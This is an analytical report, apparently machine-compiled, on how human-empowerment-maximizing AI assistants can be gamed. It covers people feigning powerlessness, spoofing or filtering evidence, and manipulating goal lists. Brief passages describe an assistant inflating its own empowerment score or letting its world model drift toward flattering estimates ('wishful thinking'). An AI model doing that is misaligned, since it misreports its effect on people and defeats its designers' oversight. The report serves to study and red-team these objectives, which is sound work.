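# Strategic exploitation of AI assistants that maximize human empowerment

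## What does an empowerment-maximizing assistant optimize, and what counts as gaming it?

An empowerment-maximizing assistant is an AI system that tries to increase what people are able to do, without first working out what they want. Researchers have built such assistants for computer games and small simulated worlds, and some have proposed the same objective for far more capable systems. The more familiar kind of assistant watches a person, estimates their goal and acts on the estimate. People who understand the rule that either kind follows can sometimes exploit it. Someone might act more helpless than they are to get help, an outsider might give the assistant false information about the people it serves, or a rival might use threats. The assistant itself might also find a way to raise its score without increasing what anyone can do.

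Suppose a household helper has ten spare hours a week to spend on two neighbours, Ana and Ben. It doesn't know what either of them wants and doesn't try to find out. Its rule is to help whoever can do least. Ana drives, has savings, and could do eight different things on an ordinary Saturday. Ben has no car and a bad knee, and could do two. So Ben gets the hours, which seems right. But the helper learned about Ben's knee and lack of a car by looking, so he would have got the same hours if he had a car hidden in a locked garage. Once Ana hears about the rule, she has some reason to stop mentioning her car. How much she could gain depends on exactly how the helper counts what a person can do.

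### Counting options in bits

The standard way of counting comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, who were looking for a utility function general enough to serve any animal or robot. They noticed that social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person have something in common: more of it means more options. Merely counting the available actions won't do, though, since two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. So they treat the world as a communication channel. The actions are the signal that goes in. The later state of the world (in the original, whatever the agent's own sensors register) is the signal that comes out. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the actions could carry:

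E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is an action or a sequence of actions, S′ is the state some steps later, and I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that observing S′ gives about which A the person chose. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) on the available actions.

A person in a corridor with one open door ends up in the same room whatever they decide, so their decision carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information about where they will be. With eight open doors to eight different rooms, it carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Extra doors increase empowerment only if the person can use them to reach somewhere new. In a four-door example from *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), opening all four leaves the person no more empowered than opening two, because one of the others is too small to get through and the last leads to a place the person can already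 reach. The person also has to control which door they go through. If a faulty mechanism sends them through a random door no matter what they press, the eight doors give them no empowerment.

The maximum in the formula is hypothetical, and nobody has to behave in the way that achieves it. Someone who has walked through the same door every day for thirty years still has 3 bits as long as the other seven stay open. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) drops the maximum and measures *effective empowerment*, the information that a person's actions carry into future states under the behaviour the person actually follows, added up over time with the near future counting for more. On that measure, the person who always uses the same door has 0 bits, and someone who uses two of the doors equally often has 1. The change is practical, because an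 assistant can collect samples of what people do but not of what they would do as ideal senders of signals. It also raises a concern about gaming, because the score now depends on a person's habits, which the person can change at will and the assistant can influence.

Neither version depends on whether the options are any good. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged this with the example of an animal that lives in total darkness but could produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Under their objective, the animal would keep both the flash and the eyes, whether or not they were useful.

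### From one person's goals to everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of goals and doesn't account for human mistakes or how to weigh several people against each other. Their replacement starts from a person's possible goals, each defined as a set of world states in which the person would have got what they wanted. Every state must satisfy at least one possible goal.

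For each goal g on the list, the assistant estimates how likely person h would be to attain it *if they were trying to*. This number, C, is 1 in states where the goal already holds and 0 in states where the process has ended without it. In every other state, it is the expected C of the next state times a discount factor slightly below 1, so goals reached later count for less. The calculation needs a *human model*, which describes how this person would act given each goal and can include their errors, habits and expectations about other people.

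*Individual power* then adds up the chances:

I_h = log₂ Σ_g C^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours goals that the person can reach reliably. Eight goals that the person is sure to reach give 3 bits, just like eight doors. If the person has an even chance of reaching each goal, then at ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham find most natural, the sum is 8 × (½)² = 2. That gives 1 bit, the same as two certain goals.

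An assistant that allows for human error will limit how many options it offers, whereas one that maximized channel capacity would offer as many as it could. Heitzig and Potham model a person who picks the intended option out of k with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how well the person chooses, and show that individual power peaks at a menu of roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. For example, with β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about nineteen options and gives 2.4 bits of power. A hundred options give 1.5 bits, while the channel capacity for a hundred distinct outcomes would be 6.6 bits.

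*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that, in its setting, high individual power guarantees a certain amount of empowerment. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee any level of individual power, because a person may have enormous influence over things that matter to none of their possible goals. In simulated random environments the two scores correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

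The next step combines people into *aggregate power*:

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h)

The parameter ξ, greater than 0, sets the *inequality aversion*, the degree to which the total favours whoever has least. Suppose Ana has 3 bits and Ben has 1 (illustrative numbers, not the paper's). With ξ = 1, the total is about 0.68. If the helper can double the number of things one of them can do, that person gains one bit. Helping Ana raises the total to 0.83, while helping Ben raises it to 1.42, a gain nearly five times as large.

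Higher values of ξ make this much stricter. Heitzig and Potham prove that with ξ = 2, no gain to three others who also start with one bit of choice can make up for taking away one person's last bit. A person with unlimited power adds nothing to the sum and so has no weight. When two people turn resources into power in the same way, the assistant will generally split the resources evenly between them, unless returns accelerate so steeply that giving everything to one person yields a higher total. The score is most sensitive to the person with the least power, as the design intends, so people may gain by appearing to have little power.

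The assistant looks beyond the present moment, to a long-term total L:

L = −log₂ E[ ( Σ_u γ^u · 2^(−η P_u) )^ρ ]

P_u is aggregate power u steps from now, and γ, below 1, discounts later steps. The parameter η penalizes periods of low power, and ρ penalizes uncertainty. The assistant picks each action a with probability proportional to 2^(β_r Q(a)), where Q(a) is the long-term power expected after a, averaged so that bad outcomes weigh more. It therefore doesn't always take the action with the highest Q(a). If one action scores one bit higher than another, the assistant takes it 2^β_r times as often, which is twice as often at β_r = 1 and eight times as often at β_r = 3.

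This is *soft maximization*. Heitzig and Potham use it because errors in the world model, or important aspects of power that the measure misses, will make some actions seem empowering when they aren't, and a full maximizer would seek those actions out. Soft maximization limits the damage, but by the same formula, anyone who can make an action look one bit better than it is still multiplies its odds by 2^β_r.

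### The assistant that estimates goals instead

The main alternative has its own formal theory, the *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the original version, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possibilities and updates it as it watches the human. Because they share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming in either behavior.

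In their example, a human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. On her own she would make two paperclips. But a robot that sees two paperclips will probably conclude that she wants paperclips and make ninety, worth 45.9 to her, when fifty of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each, provided that the robot reads this as near-indifference. She is choosing her behaviour for its effect on the robot's beliefs, which is welcome in this theory and not deceptive, since both players want the same thing.

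Later work has made such *goal-inferring assistants* much more practical. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained one to help people build houses in the game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. They stress that the assistant also needs a human model, which predicts how a person will respond to its actions. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let the human's preference change from round to round, and give efficient algorithms with guarantees for both players, assuming the whole sequence of preferences is settled before play begins. They also prove fundamental limits on how well the pair can learn when preferences can react to earlier rounds.

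The assistant that Heitzig and Potham propose is *goal-agnostic*. It has a list of goals a person might hold but no belief about which of them the person does hold, so nobody can teach it their preferences, and Ana could not signal hers by making one paperclip and one staple. She can still give it orders. An assistant that reliably does A when told A, and B when told B, lets its user achieve two more goals, and Heitzig and Potham show that their assistant would therefore commit itself to following such orders when it can. Evidence about what people are *able* to do does change its general conduct.

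An assistant that maximizes empowerment is appealing mainly because people's goals are hard to identify. Myers and colleagues point out that people make choices that are poor by their own standards, may not know what they want, and change their minds. An assistant that optimizes the wrong reward can do real harm. Heitzig and Potham add that the same behaviour often fits many different goals, so watching longer may not reveal the right one. In simulations by Du and colleagues, goal inference worked better when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. When the list was long or left out the true goal, goal inference failed and their empowerment-based helper did better.

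Myers and colleagues also argue theoretically that, if a person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states and every state is reachable, effective empowerment over a long enough horizon sets a lower limit on the (squared) reward that the person will obtain on average. Real people's wishes are surely not spread evenly, so it is debatable how reassuring this result is. Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to move gradually from one kind of assistant towards the other, by weighting the goals on the list by a slowly updating estimate of what the person wants.

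### Goodhart's law and its adversarial form

Every quantity described so far is a proxy, presumably for people's actual ability to live as they choose. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and people apply it to almost any measure used as a target. Some advocates of empowerment claim that their objective escapes the law, but the name covers several different failures.

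*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, with basketball as the running example. In the *regressional* form, picking the case with the highest measurement also favours errors that inflate it, so the true value is predictably lower. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. In the *causal* form, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a person who takes up basketball in order to grow taller. In the *extremal* form, the usual relationship between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values. The tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. In the *adversarial* form, another agent with different aims learns the measure and adapts to it, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height.

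The adversarial form matters most here. A decision-maker wants one thing but optimizes a proxy for it, while a second party wants something different and competes for the same resources. Once the second party knows the proxy, they have an incentive to arrange matters so that the cases that score high on it are also the ones that serve them. Optimizing the proxy then serves the second party's goal instead of the decision-maker's. This requires no hacking, only knowledge of the proxy and some control over the cases the decision-maker will choose from.

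Garrabrant admits to having few defences to offer. One is to keep the proxy secret, as an employer might, though this is unlikely to work against an adversary much smarter than oneself. The other is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that adversaries have almost no influence over which option scores highest, though Garrabrant explicitly declines to call this a good plan. Empowerment is a fairly simple proxy, but Heitzig and Potham use soft maximization, which deliberately avoids optimizing it hard. Garrabrant also notes that an adversary can rig a few extreme cases more easily than all cases, which would be an argument for avoiding extremes. It's not obvious which consideration matters more for an assistant, and the answer probably depends on how many of the options an adversary can influence.

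*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) further divides the adversarial form by whether the decision-maker has given the other party an incentive. It calls the form without an incentive *adversarial misalignment* and connects it with Campbell's law, the observation that the more a social indicator is used for decisions, the more people corrupt it. In the paper's simplest model, a regulator's metric is the true goal plus an irrelevant quantity X. The agent sees this and favours cases that have a high X and also serve its own goal. When the regulator later selects for a high metric, it selects the agent's cases.

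Where the regulator does offer an incentive, they call the resulting failure a *cobra effect*, after the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In a *normal* cobra effect, the agent changes the causes behind the metric, as the breeders did. In a *non-causal* one, the agent only optimizes hard for the metric it now has a stake in, which is enough to cause regressional or extremal failure.

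These are general models, and applying them to empowerment is an extrapolation, but they fit the helper's situation rather well. If Ana keeps quiet about her car, that is a case of Campbell's law that can be called *feigned disempowerment*. If she sells the car because people without cars get more hours, that is a cobra effect. The helper's measurement of her is accurate, and she really can do less than before. If the designers tell an assistant to maximize its empowerment score, the assistant becomes the agent with a new stake in a metric, and it may run into the non-causal version without intending to cheat.

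### What there is to game

Gaming an empowerment-maximizing assistant means using knowledge of its rule to change its score or its help without making people more able to attain things. An honest mistake about Ben's knee does the same damage but is not gaming. Someone can intervene in three places.

The most obvious thing to game is a person's apparent power. The assistant never observes what Ana could do, only what she does, owns and mentions, and she controls much of that. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) distinguishes *spoofing*, which is manufacturing false evidence, from *filtering*, which is hiding some of the true evidence. Filtering can work even where nobody can fake data, and hiding a car is easier than faking a bad knee. A third party can also spoof or filter the evidence about someone else.

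The human model holds the assumptions that apply before any particular evidence comes in: who counts as a person, what actions people have, how well they choose, and what they might want. Anyone left out of the sum becomes a *bystander*, whose losses don't lower the assistant's score. Heitzig and Potham concede that the list of possible goals is open to distortion and manipulation, because some goals come in many more variants than others. Suppose the only goal within someone's reach is lunch. That person has 0 bits. If the list instead counts eight kinds of sandwich as eight goals, all of them available, the same person has 3 bits and no more food. One remedy they consider is to drop the separate list and treat every state in the world model as a goal. The list can then no longer be manipulated, but the score depends on how finely the model divides up the world.

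The last is the *estimator*, the formula or trained network with which the assistant computes a person's empowerment. Exact calculation is infeasible outside small worlds, so for their experiments with real users Du and colleagues simulated random futures and measured how widely the end points scattered. This approximation was usually good enough in their simpler grid world, where a helper moves heavy blocks out of a person's way. But its errors occasionally led the helper to put a block on the spot the person was trying to reach, even though nobody had tampered with anything. Heitzig and Potham worry about a less innocent-looking version, in which the training of the world model or the choice of goals drifts towards whatever raises the score. They call it "wishful thinking" and consider it a particular danger for the part of the model that describes how people behave.

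## Does it pay to look powerless?

When several people compete for limited help, it usually does. In Heitzig and Potham's formula for aggregate power, P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I), a small gain in power for person h raises P by that gain times

ξ · 2^(−ξ I_h) / Σ_j 2^(−ξ I_j)

The denominator is the same for everyone, so the weight on a person is proportional to 2^(−ξ I_h). A person with one bit less power has twice the weight at ξ = 1 and four times the weight at ξ = 2. At ξ = 2, someone with no bits has 64 times the weight of someone with 3 bits.

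When the assistant helps by adding options, it favours the weak even more, because a new option adds more bits to a short list than to a long one. At ξ = 1, giving a third option to someone who has two subtracts 1/6 from the sum inside the logarithm, while giving a ninth to someone who has eight subtracts 1/72, a twelfth as much. But the I in the formula is the assistant's estimate, so anyone who can lower that estimate without losing options gets the extra weight.

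### Two neighbours and twelve options

This example applies Heitzig and Potham's formula but does not come from their paper. Ana can still do eight things on a Saturday. Ben now has a bus pass, so he can do four things instead of two. The helper has time to add twelve options, split between them in any way. Individual power here is log₂ of the number of options, and ξ = 1.

For a fixed total number of options, P is highest when Ana and Ben have equal numbers. If both neighbours are open about what they can do, the helper gives Ana four options and Ben eight, so that each has 12, and P is log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits.

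Now suppose Ana hides six options by not mentioning her car. The helper counts two options for Ana and four for Ben, then gives Ana seven more and Ben five more, so that each appears to have nine. Counting the car, Ana has 15 and Ben has 9, so true aggregate power is −log₂(1/15 + 1/9), about 2.49 bits.

Total power falls by only 0.09 bits, though Ben has lost a quarter of the options he would have had. His power falls by 0.42 bits, but Ana's rises by 0.32, which offsets most of his loss. Someone auditing the helper by true total power, if they could measure it, would barely notice the harm to Ben.

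The same reasoning works for any number of people. With n people, S options among them and M to hand out, an honest population ends up at (S + M)/n each. Someone who hides d options lowers the apparent total by d and everyone's level by d/n, and still has the d hidden options on top. The gain is

d − d/n = d(1 − 1/n)

and everyone else loses d/n. With two people, Ana keeps half of what she hides. With a hundred, she would keep 99% of it, and each of the others would lose an amount too small to complain about.

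This expression doesn't depend on what the others do. As long as the helper has enough to bring everyone to the same apparent level, Ana gains by hiding options whether or not Ben is honest, and the same is true for Ben. If both hide the same number of options, each gets the same help as if both had been honest, but whoever stops hiding first gets less.

When the helper has less to give, only bigger lies work. If it had only two options to give, Ben would get both unless Ana appeared to have fewer than six. She would gain nothing by hiding one option, but hiding six would get her both of the options that would otherwise go to Ben.

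Choosing a small ξ doesn't weaken the incentive to look powerless in this example, because every positive ξ leads to the same equal split, as does adding up everyone's bits. The incentive comes from the logarithm, which makes each extra option worth less than the one before. ξ matters when one person takes more work to help. If an hour of work gives Ana four new options but gives Ben only one, the helper aims to leave Ana with twice as many options as Ben at ξ = 1 and about 1.6 times as many at ξ = 2. A softly maximizing assistant wouldn't hit any of these splits exactly, but hiding shifts its odds in the same direction.

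Economists proved in the 1970s that people in an exchange market can gain by misrepresenting what they own under any rule that is efficient and leaves no trader worse off than not trading. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) has a result closer to an assistant with a very high ξ, for which P depends almost entirely on whoever has least. It proves that every mechanism that always maximizes the utility of the worst-off person is "obviously manipulable", even with three people and four items, and even if the mechanism uses chance. Roughly, a lie is obvious if its best possible outcome is better than honesty's best, or its worst is better than honesty's worst, so people can spot it without knowing anything about each other.

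I would not rely too heavily on this theorem. The people in it lie about how much they value each item, which a goal-agnostic assistant doesn't ask, and their values always add up to 1, so nobody can claim to be poorer overall. The theorem does show that protecting the worst-off and discouraging lies can conflict even in very small cases.

### Really giving options up

Simple arithmetic shows why a person's last bit of power is protected at ξ = 2 (Heitzig and Potham's Corollary 4.1). Take four people with one bit each. Each contributes 2^(−2) = ¼ to the sum, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If one person drops to 0 bits, they contribute 1 on their own. The other three always add something positive, however powerful they become, so the sum exceeds 1 and P falls below 0.

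In general, the result protects one person against gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 others, which is one other person at ξ = 1 and seven at ξ = 3. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, uses ξ = 1 because that already protects a person's "last binary choice" against any gain to one other person. The 2026 paper leaves ξ open. It acknowledges that so much inequality aversion may seem extreme, but defends it on the grounds that individuals have certain minimal rights.

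The same arithmetic rewards people who have lost power. Suppose one of the four has already dropped to 0 bits, so the sum is 1.75. Giving that person one bit back lowers the sum to 1, while making the other three almost infinitely powerful would lower it to slightly more than 1. The assistant therefore helps the person at 0 bits first, no matter how much the others could have achieved with the help. The rule is meant to protect people's last choice, but it also shows everyone that having no power gets them helped first.

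Still, a person who loses options and has them restored only ends up where they began. In the example of the neighbours, if Ana really gets rid of the car and nothing she gets for it gives her new options, the helper brings both of them to nine. Ana gave up six options but is only three worse off than if she had kept the car, because Ben loses the other three. By the same derivation as before, someone who gives up d options in a group of n people ends up only d/n options worse off. In a group of a hundred, the person would bear 1% of the loss, so even a small benefit that the assistant doesn't count, such as not having to work or maintain a car, can make giving things up worthwhile.

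| What the neighbours do | Ana really has | Ben really has | P as the helper computes it | True P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are open | 12 | 12 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Ana hides 6 options | 15 | 9 | 2.17 | 2.49 |
| Ana gives up 6 options | 9 | 9 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Both hide 3 options | 12 | 12 | 2.17 | 2.58 |

The helper computes the same score in the last three cases. Ben ends up with nine options whether Ana hides the car or gets rid of it, but only getting rid of it causes a real loss. Designers therefore have a reason not to punish concealment so hard that people turn to real losses instead. If Ana does get rid of the car, helping her is not a mistake, because she then needs the help.

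### Playing confused

Ana could also leave her options visible but use them badly. The human model estimates how well a person chooses, so someone who mishandles instructions and chooses badly will appear to have less power. This tactic works much less well than hiding a car.

The person in the earlier example had a choosing ability, β, of 3 and a best menu of about nineteen options. If they behave as though β were 1, the best menu shrinks to two options and the estimate of their power drops from 2.4 bits to 0.1. At ξ = 1 their weight rises nearly fivefold, but the assistant has reason to think that more options would only overwhelm them.

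Someone who plays confused will probably also have to repeat themselves. Heitzig and Potham analyse an assistant that chooses how many times a person must confirm an order before it acts. In their example, a person who errs 10% of the time confirms once. Putting a 30% error rate into the same formula gives two confirmations. The person playing confused therefore gets short menus and extra questions, which are some help but seldom what they wanted. They might also get an easier life. According to the 2025 paper, if a person's ability to choose varies with the situation, the assistant has an incentive to bring about situations in which they choose well.

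Underperforming is easier against an assistant that measures effective empowerment, because that measure depends on what people actually do. Ana could leave the car parked instead of hiding or crashing it. It is less clear that this would get her more help, since the objective in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has no inequality aversion, and a person who never varies their behaviour may seem to have little to gain. The paper's experiments used only simulated humans, and it acknowledges that real people may behave differently.

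### Staying dependent

A person can also exploit a helper without deception or loss by never developing an ability that the help makes unnecessary. If the helper always drives Ben wherever he wants to go, he has little reason to learn to drive.

*The Samaritan's Dilemma* (Buchanan 2025, reprinting a 1975 essay) describes an active and a passive version of the dilemma. *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* (Sescon) ranks the payoffs from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In the active version, the helper gets 4 by helping someone who works and 3 by helping someone who doesn't. Refusing to help brings only 2 or 1, so the helper always helps. The recipient gets 3 by accepting help and working, but 4 by accepting help and working less, so they work less. In the passive version, the helper would rather not help someone who is working but can't bear to abandon someone who isn't. This creates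 two stable outcomes, and the recipient can secure the one they prefer by refusing to work. Sescon compares the helper's position to facing a ransom demand.

According to an essay in ProMarket, the way out of the Samaritan's dilemma is what Buchanan called strategic courage. The helper withholds help for a time, tolerates seeing someone suffer, and waits for the recipient to make an effort. Buchanan thought modern people had become too soft for this. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* builds altruism into a formal model of the problem and finds that more altruistic helpers are less likely to show such courage. In the model, an altruistic helper faces the dilemma only if they also dislike helping someone who makes no effort in return.

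An assistant that maximizes empowerment has no such dislike. Worse, individual power includes the assistant's help, because the chance C of attaining a goal depends on how the assistant will behave. If the assistant reliably drives Ben anywhere, Ben counts as having as many places to go as someone with a licence. His dependence doesn't lower the score, and anyone else who could have used the assistant as a driver loses out.

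The long-term total L might make the assistant willing to withhold help, provided that the human model predicts that people will make an effort once help stops. Suppose ξ = ρ = 1 and the assistant drives Ben everywhere (again this report's example, not the paper's). If it keeps driving him, he has 1 bit of power forever. If it stops, he has 0 bits for one month, learns to drive, and then has 2 bits forever. The assistant tries to minimize the discounted sum of 2^(−ηP) over the months. With a discount factor of 0.9 and η = 1, the sum is 5 if it keeps driving and 3.25 if it stops, so it stops. With a discount factor of 0.5, the sums are 1 and 1.25, so it keeps driving. It also keeps driving if the discount factor stays at 0.9 but η rises to 4, because a high η severely penalizes any period of low power. A high η, which is meant to keep people's power steady, can therefore make the assistant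 behave like Buchanan's soft Samaritan.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a different remedy for dependence. Designers can make the assistant plan as though, at each step, there is a small probability that it will stop working or even turn into an agent that minimizes people's power. Power that relies on the assistant then counts for less, so teaching Ben to drive looks better than driving him. This hedge against breakdowns would work on dependence whether or not Ben chose it, but it does nothing about hidden options.

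The type of help also matters. Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help substitutes for the recipient's own effort. In his example, a poor farming household works four hours. Food aid that just covers its shortfall doesn't change this, while more generous food aid cuts it to two. If the household also has land to spare, a tractor and some training raise it to eight. Empowerment should favour the tractor, since it opens up more futures than a full larder does, though a household without extra land may simply rent the tractor out and work less. (His data on Philippine households fit the theory loosely: gifts and transfers went with less work on the whole, but with more among people who already worked a lot.)

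### When it gains nothing, or backfires

When the assistant serves only one person, P is ξ times that person's power. The weight drops out, and the gain from hiding, d(1 − 1/n), is zero at n = 1. Ana might even lose by hiding the car, since an assistant that doesn't know about it won't offer to fix the brakes. Someone alone with an assistant may have other reasons to mislead it, but looking weak won't get them a larger share.

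This holds only if helping uses no time or money. Suppose that, to save either, the designers make the helper stop when one more option would add less than about 0.12 bits, which happens at around twelve options. Ana, who has eight, gets four more. If she hides six, she gets ten and ends up with 18, so she keeps the full value of what she hid, as she would in an infinitely large crowd. The rival claimants here are the people who pay for the helper's time, although the model doesn't include them.

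Strongly increasing returns reverse the incentive. If m units of a resource give a person f(m) bits, Heitzig and Potham's assistant abandons the equal split only when f curves upward so steeply that 2^(−ξ f(m)) is no longer convex. The split therefore stays equal as long as f″ < ξ ln 2 · (f′)². A linear f meets this condition, even though the number of options then grows exponentially with m. They think a linear f is plausible for money, which people can spend on having others make independent choices in their favour.

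Looking capable is the better strategy only if the returns to help increase steeply enough, as they do when partial help is useless. Suppose that Ana and Ben have no car, no savings and one option each, and the helper can give ten driving lessons. A person needs all ten to get a licence, which would raise their options from one to eight. At ξ = 1, splitting the lessons equally leaves P at −1, while giving all ten to one person raises it to about −0.17. The helper will therefore give them all to whoever seems more likely to pass, and if Ben has pretended to be clumsy, they will go to Ana. Degrees, visas and rental deposits work in roughly this way, so the same person might do best to look helpless when asking for lifts and capable when asking for a course.

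### People who know the rule

Everything so far assumes that people know how the assistant decides and act on it. Heitzig and Potham instead use a human model that doesn't depend on the assistant's policy. They explicitly do not assume that people play a best response to the policy, because people can't observe it. The model can include how people adapt to the assistant's past actions.

The 2025 paper assumes, for practical reasons, that people have fixed beliefs about how others will act and expect the worst of anything the assistant hasn't publicly ruled out. These assumptions let the assistant work out human behaviour before choosing its own, which avoids the trouble that arises when a game has several equilibria. The paper acknowledges that the pessimism isn't meant to be realistic. Its purpose is to give the assistant a reason to make binding promises.

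Heitzig and Potham show that an assistant serving one rational person does best to commit openly to the policy it would have followed anyway, because people can plan better around predictable behaviour. An assistant that did this with a whole neighbourhood would make its policy public, and the neighbours could then respond to it in the way the model assumes they won't. As far as I can tell, it is an open question whether an assistant that foresaw this would still commit so openly.

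Heitzig and Potham's propositions also assume that the state of the world is known, so they do not cover what Ana keeps locked in her garage. The corollary about a person's last bit concerns actual power, and it holds whether or not anyone cheats. No one has tested whether an assistant that has to estimate power from behaviour would protect the people who have least once everyone has an interest in being counted among them. Heitzig and Potham write that they did not investigate how people can influence one another's power, and they recommend studying it with both game theory and experiments. They also call for independent red-teaming of the whole approach.

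An assistant's past experience could fill part of the gap. If people in the neighbourhood tend to stop mentioning their cars a few weeks after the helper arrives, a helper that models how people adapt could learn this and give less weight to the silence. But then an honest person without a car would get less help than they should.

### What an assistant can see in one conversation

This would matter less if an assistant could observe what people are able to do, but chat assistants, the kind most people use, see very little of it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, for signs that it was disempowering its users. For privacy reasons, they could examine only single transcripts, so they could not see what the same person wrote elsewhere or did afterwards.

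This limited what the study could measure, so it doesn't estimate how many options people have. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values, so a prisoner can be empowered and a millionaire disempowered. Even these rarely show up in a transcript, because people don't usually state their values, so the study mostly rates the *potential* for disempowerment. It found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations.

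The study's closest measure of apparent powerlessness is vulnerability, meaning acute distress, isolation or a collapse of support. About one conversation in 300 showed severe signs of it. Sharma and colleagues compared their automated ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level on a four-level scale. But the human raters were also judging conversations, so neither they nor the software could have known whether a user who claimed to be completely alone really was.

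The study also found that signs of vulnerability became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues can't tell why. Users might have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or the group of people who leave ratings might have changed. Users might also have been worse off, though the researchers doubt it. They don't discuss pretence, and nothing suggests that these users had any reason for it, since Claude wasn't dividing a fixed amount of help among them. If it had been, feigned trouble would have been a fourth possible explanation, and the researchers could not have told it apart from the other three using the transcripts alone.

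People understate their needs, too. Some of the vulnerable users were hiding their symptoms from a therapist or doctor, and an assistant that gave less help to people with professional support would have missed their need. To judge need more accurately, an assistant would have to look outside the conversation, at bank records, medical files or the inside of a garage. Users would then lose much of the privacy that limited Sharma and colleagues to one transcript at a time.

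## How often do people feign need, and what deters them?

Nobody has measured how often people feign need in front of an assistant that maximizes empowerment. Governments face a similar problem, because they also want to help whoever has least but can't see what people really have. In many poorer countries, most households pay no income tax, so the state has no record of what they earn. Officials instead go door to door asking about roofs, refrigerators and schooling, and a formula uses the answers to predict how poor each household is. Economists call this a *proxy-means test*. The helper does roughly the same when it judges Ana and Ben by what it can see from the street.

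### What officials and households did

Colombia's Census of the Poor scored families from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families with 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million city dwellers from 1994 to 2003. In the early years, many Colombians thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the main oddity in the data is a burst of interviews around mayoral elections. Sometime after July 1997, the central government gave local officials the scoring formula. From 1998 on, far more families scored just under the cutoff than just over it, and the gap widened in later years. Camacho and Conover found no such gap when they computed the same score from ordinary household surveys, where nobody stood to gain anything.

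A rough estimate is that about three million people got a falsely low score. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified, and it cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. Most of the identified cheating looks like the work of officials. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31, with the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Local politicians could win votes by getting more people into the programme, and the gap at a score of 47 was larger where elections were close. It was smaller where there were more community organizations or newspaper readers, but that association was less than half as strong.

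So the Colombian case is good evidence of what happens when people who profit from false claims learn the formula, but weaker evidence of whether people lie about themselves. The program also had a sharp cutoff, so a family at 48 could gain a great deal by losing one point, while a family at 80 had little chance of qualifying. Aggregate power has no cutoff, so cheating would not cluster at one point in the data and would be harder for an auditor to spot.

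In *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found a sizable cluster at a benefit cutoff in the national welfare programme of the country of Georgia, where households themselves had manipulated their eligibility.

The best test of whether people actually give things up to appear needy comes from Indonesia. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, built an experiment into the government's 2015 census of 25 million poorer households. In randomly chosen provinces, interviewers asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television. Elsewhere they asked how many rooms it had. A separate random split decided whether they asked about mobile-phone SIM cards or a modern toilet. About six months later, a different national survey asked nearly 300,000 households about all four.

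In the television provinces, households were 15% less likely to report owning a television (1.7 percentage points, from a base of about 11%), as if one owner in seven had concealed it. The later survey did not affect anyone's benefits, so these owners gained nothing by hiding a television. The difference had disappeared after another year.

Banerjee and colleagues obtained sales figures from retailers to check whether people had hidden their televisions or stopped buying them. For the reported drop to be real, sales would have had to fall by 61%, but they didn't fall at all. At least 96% of the drop was misreporting. The number of SIM cards didn't change either. In the example of the neighbours, this would mean that some people hid the car and hardly anyone sold it, and hiding it is less wasteful.

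But the Indonesian formula is secret and uses 34 kinds of assets and housing characteristics. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that simpler rules, such as one charity's early practice of choosing households with thatched roofs, distort behaviour more. An assistant that openly committed to its policy would be closer to the thatched-roof rule than to the Indonesian formula.

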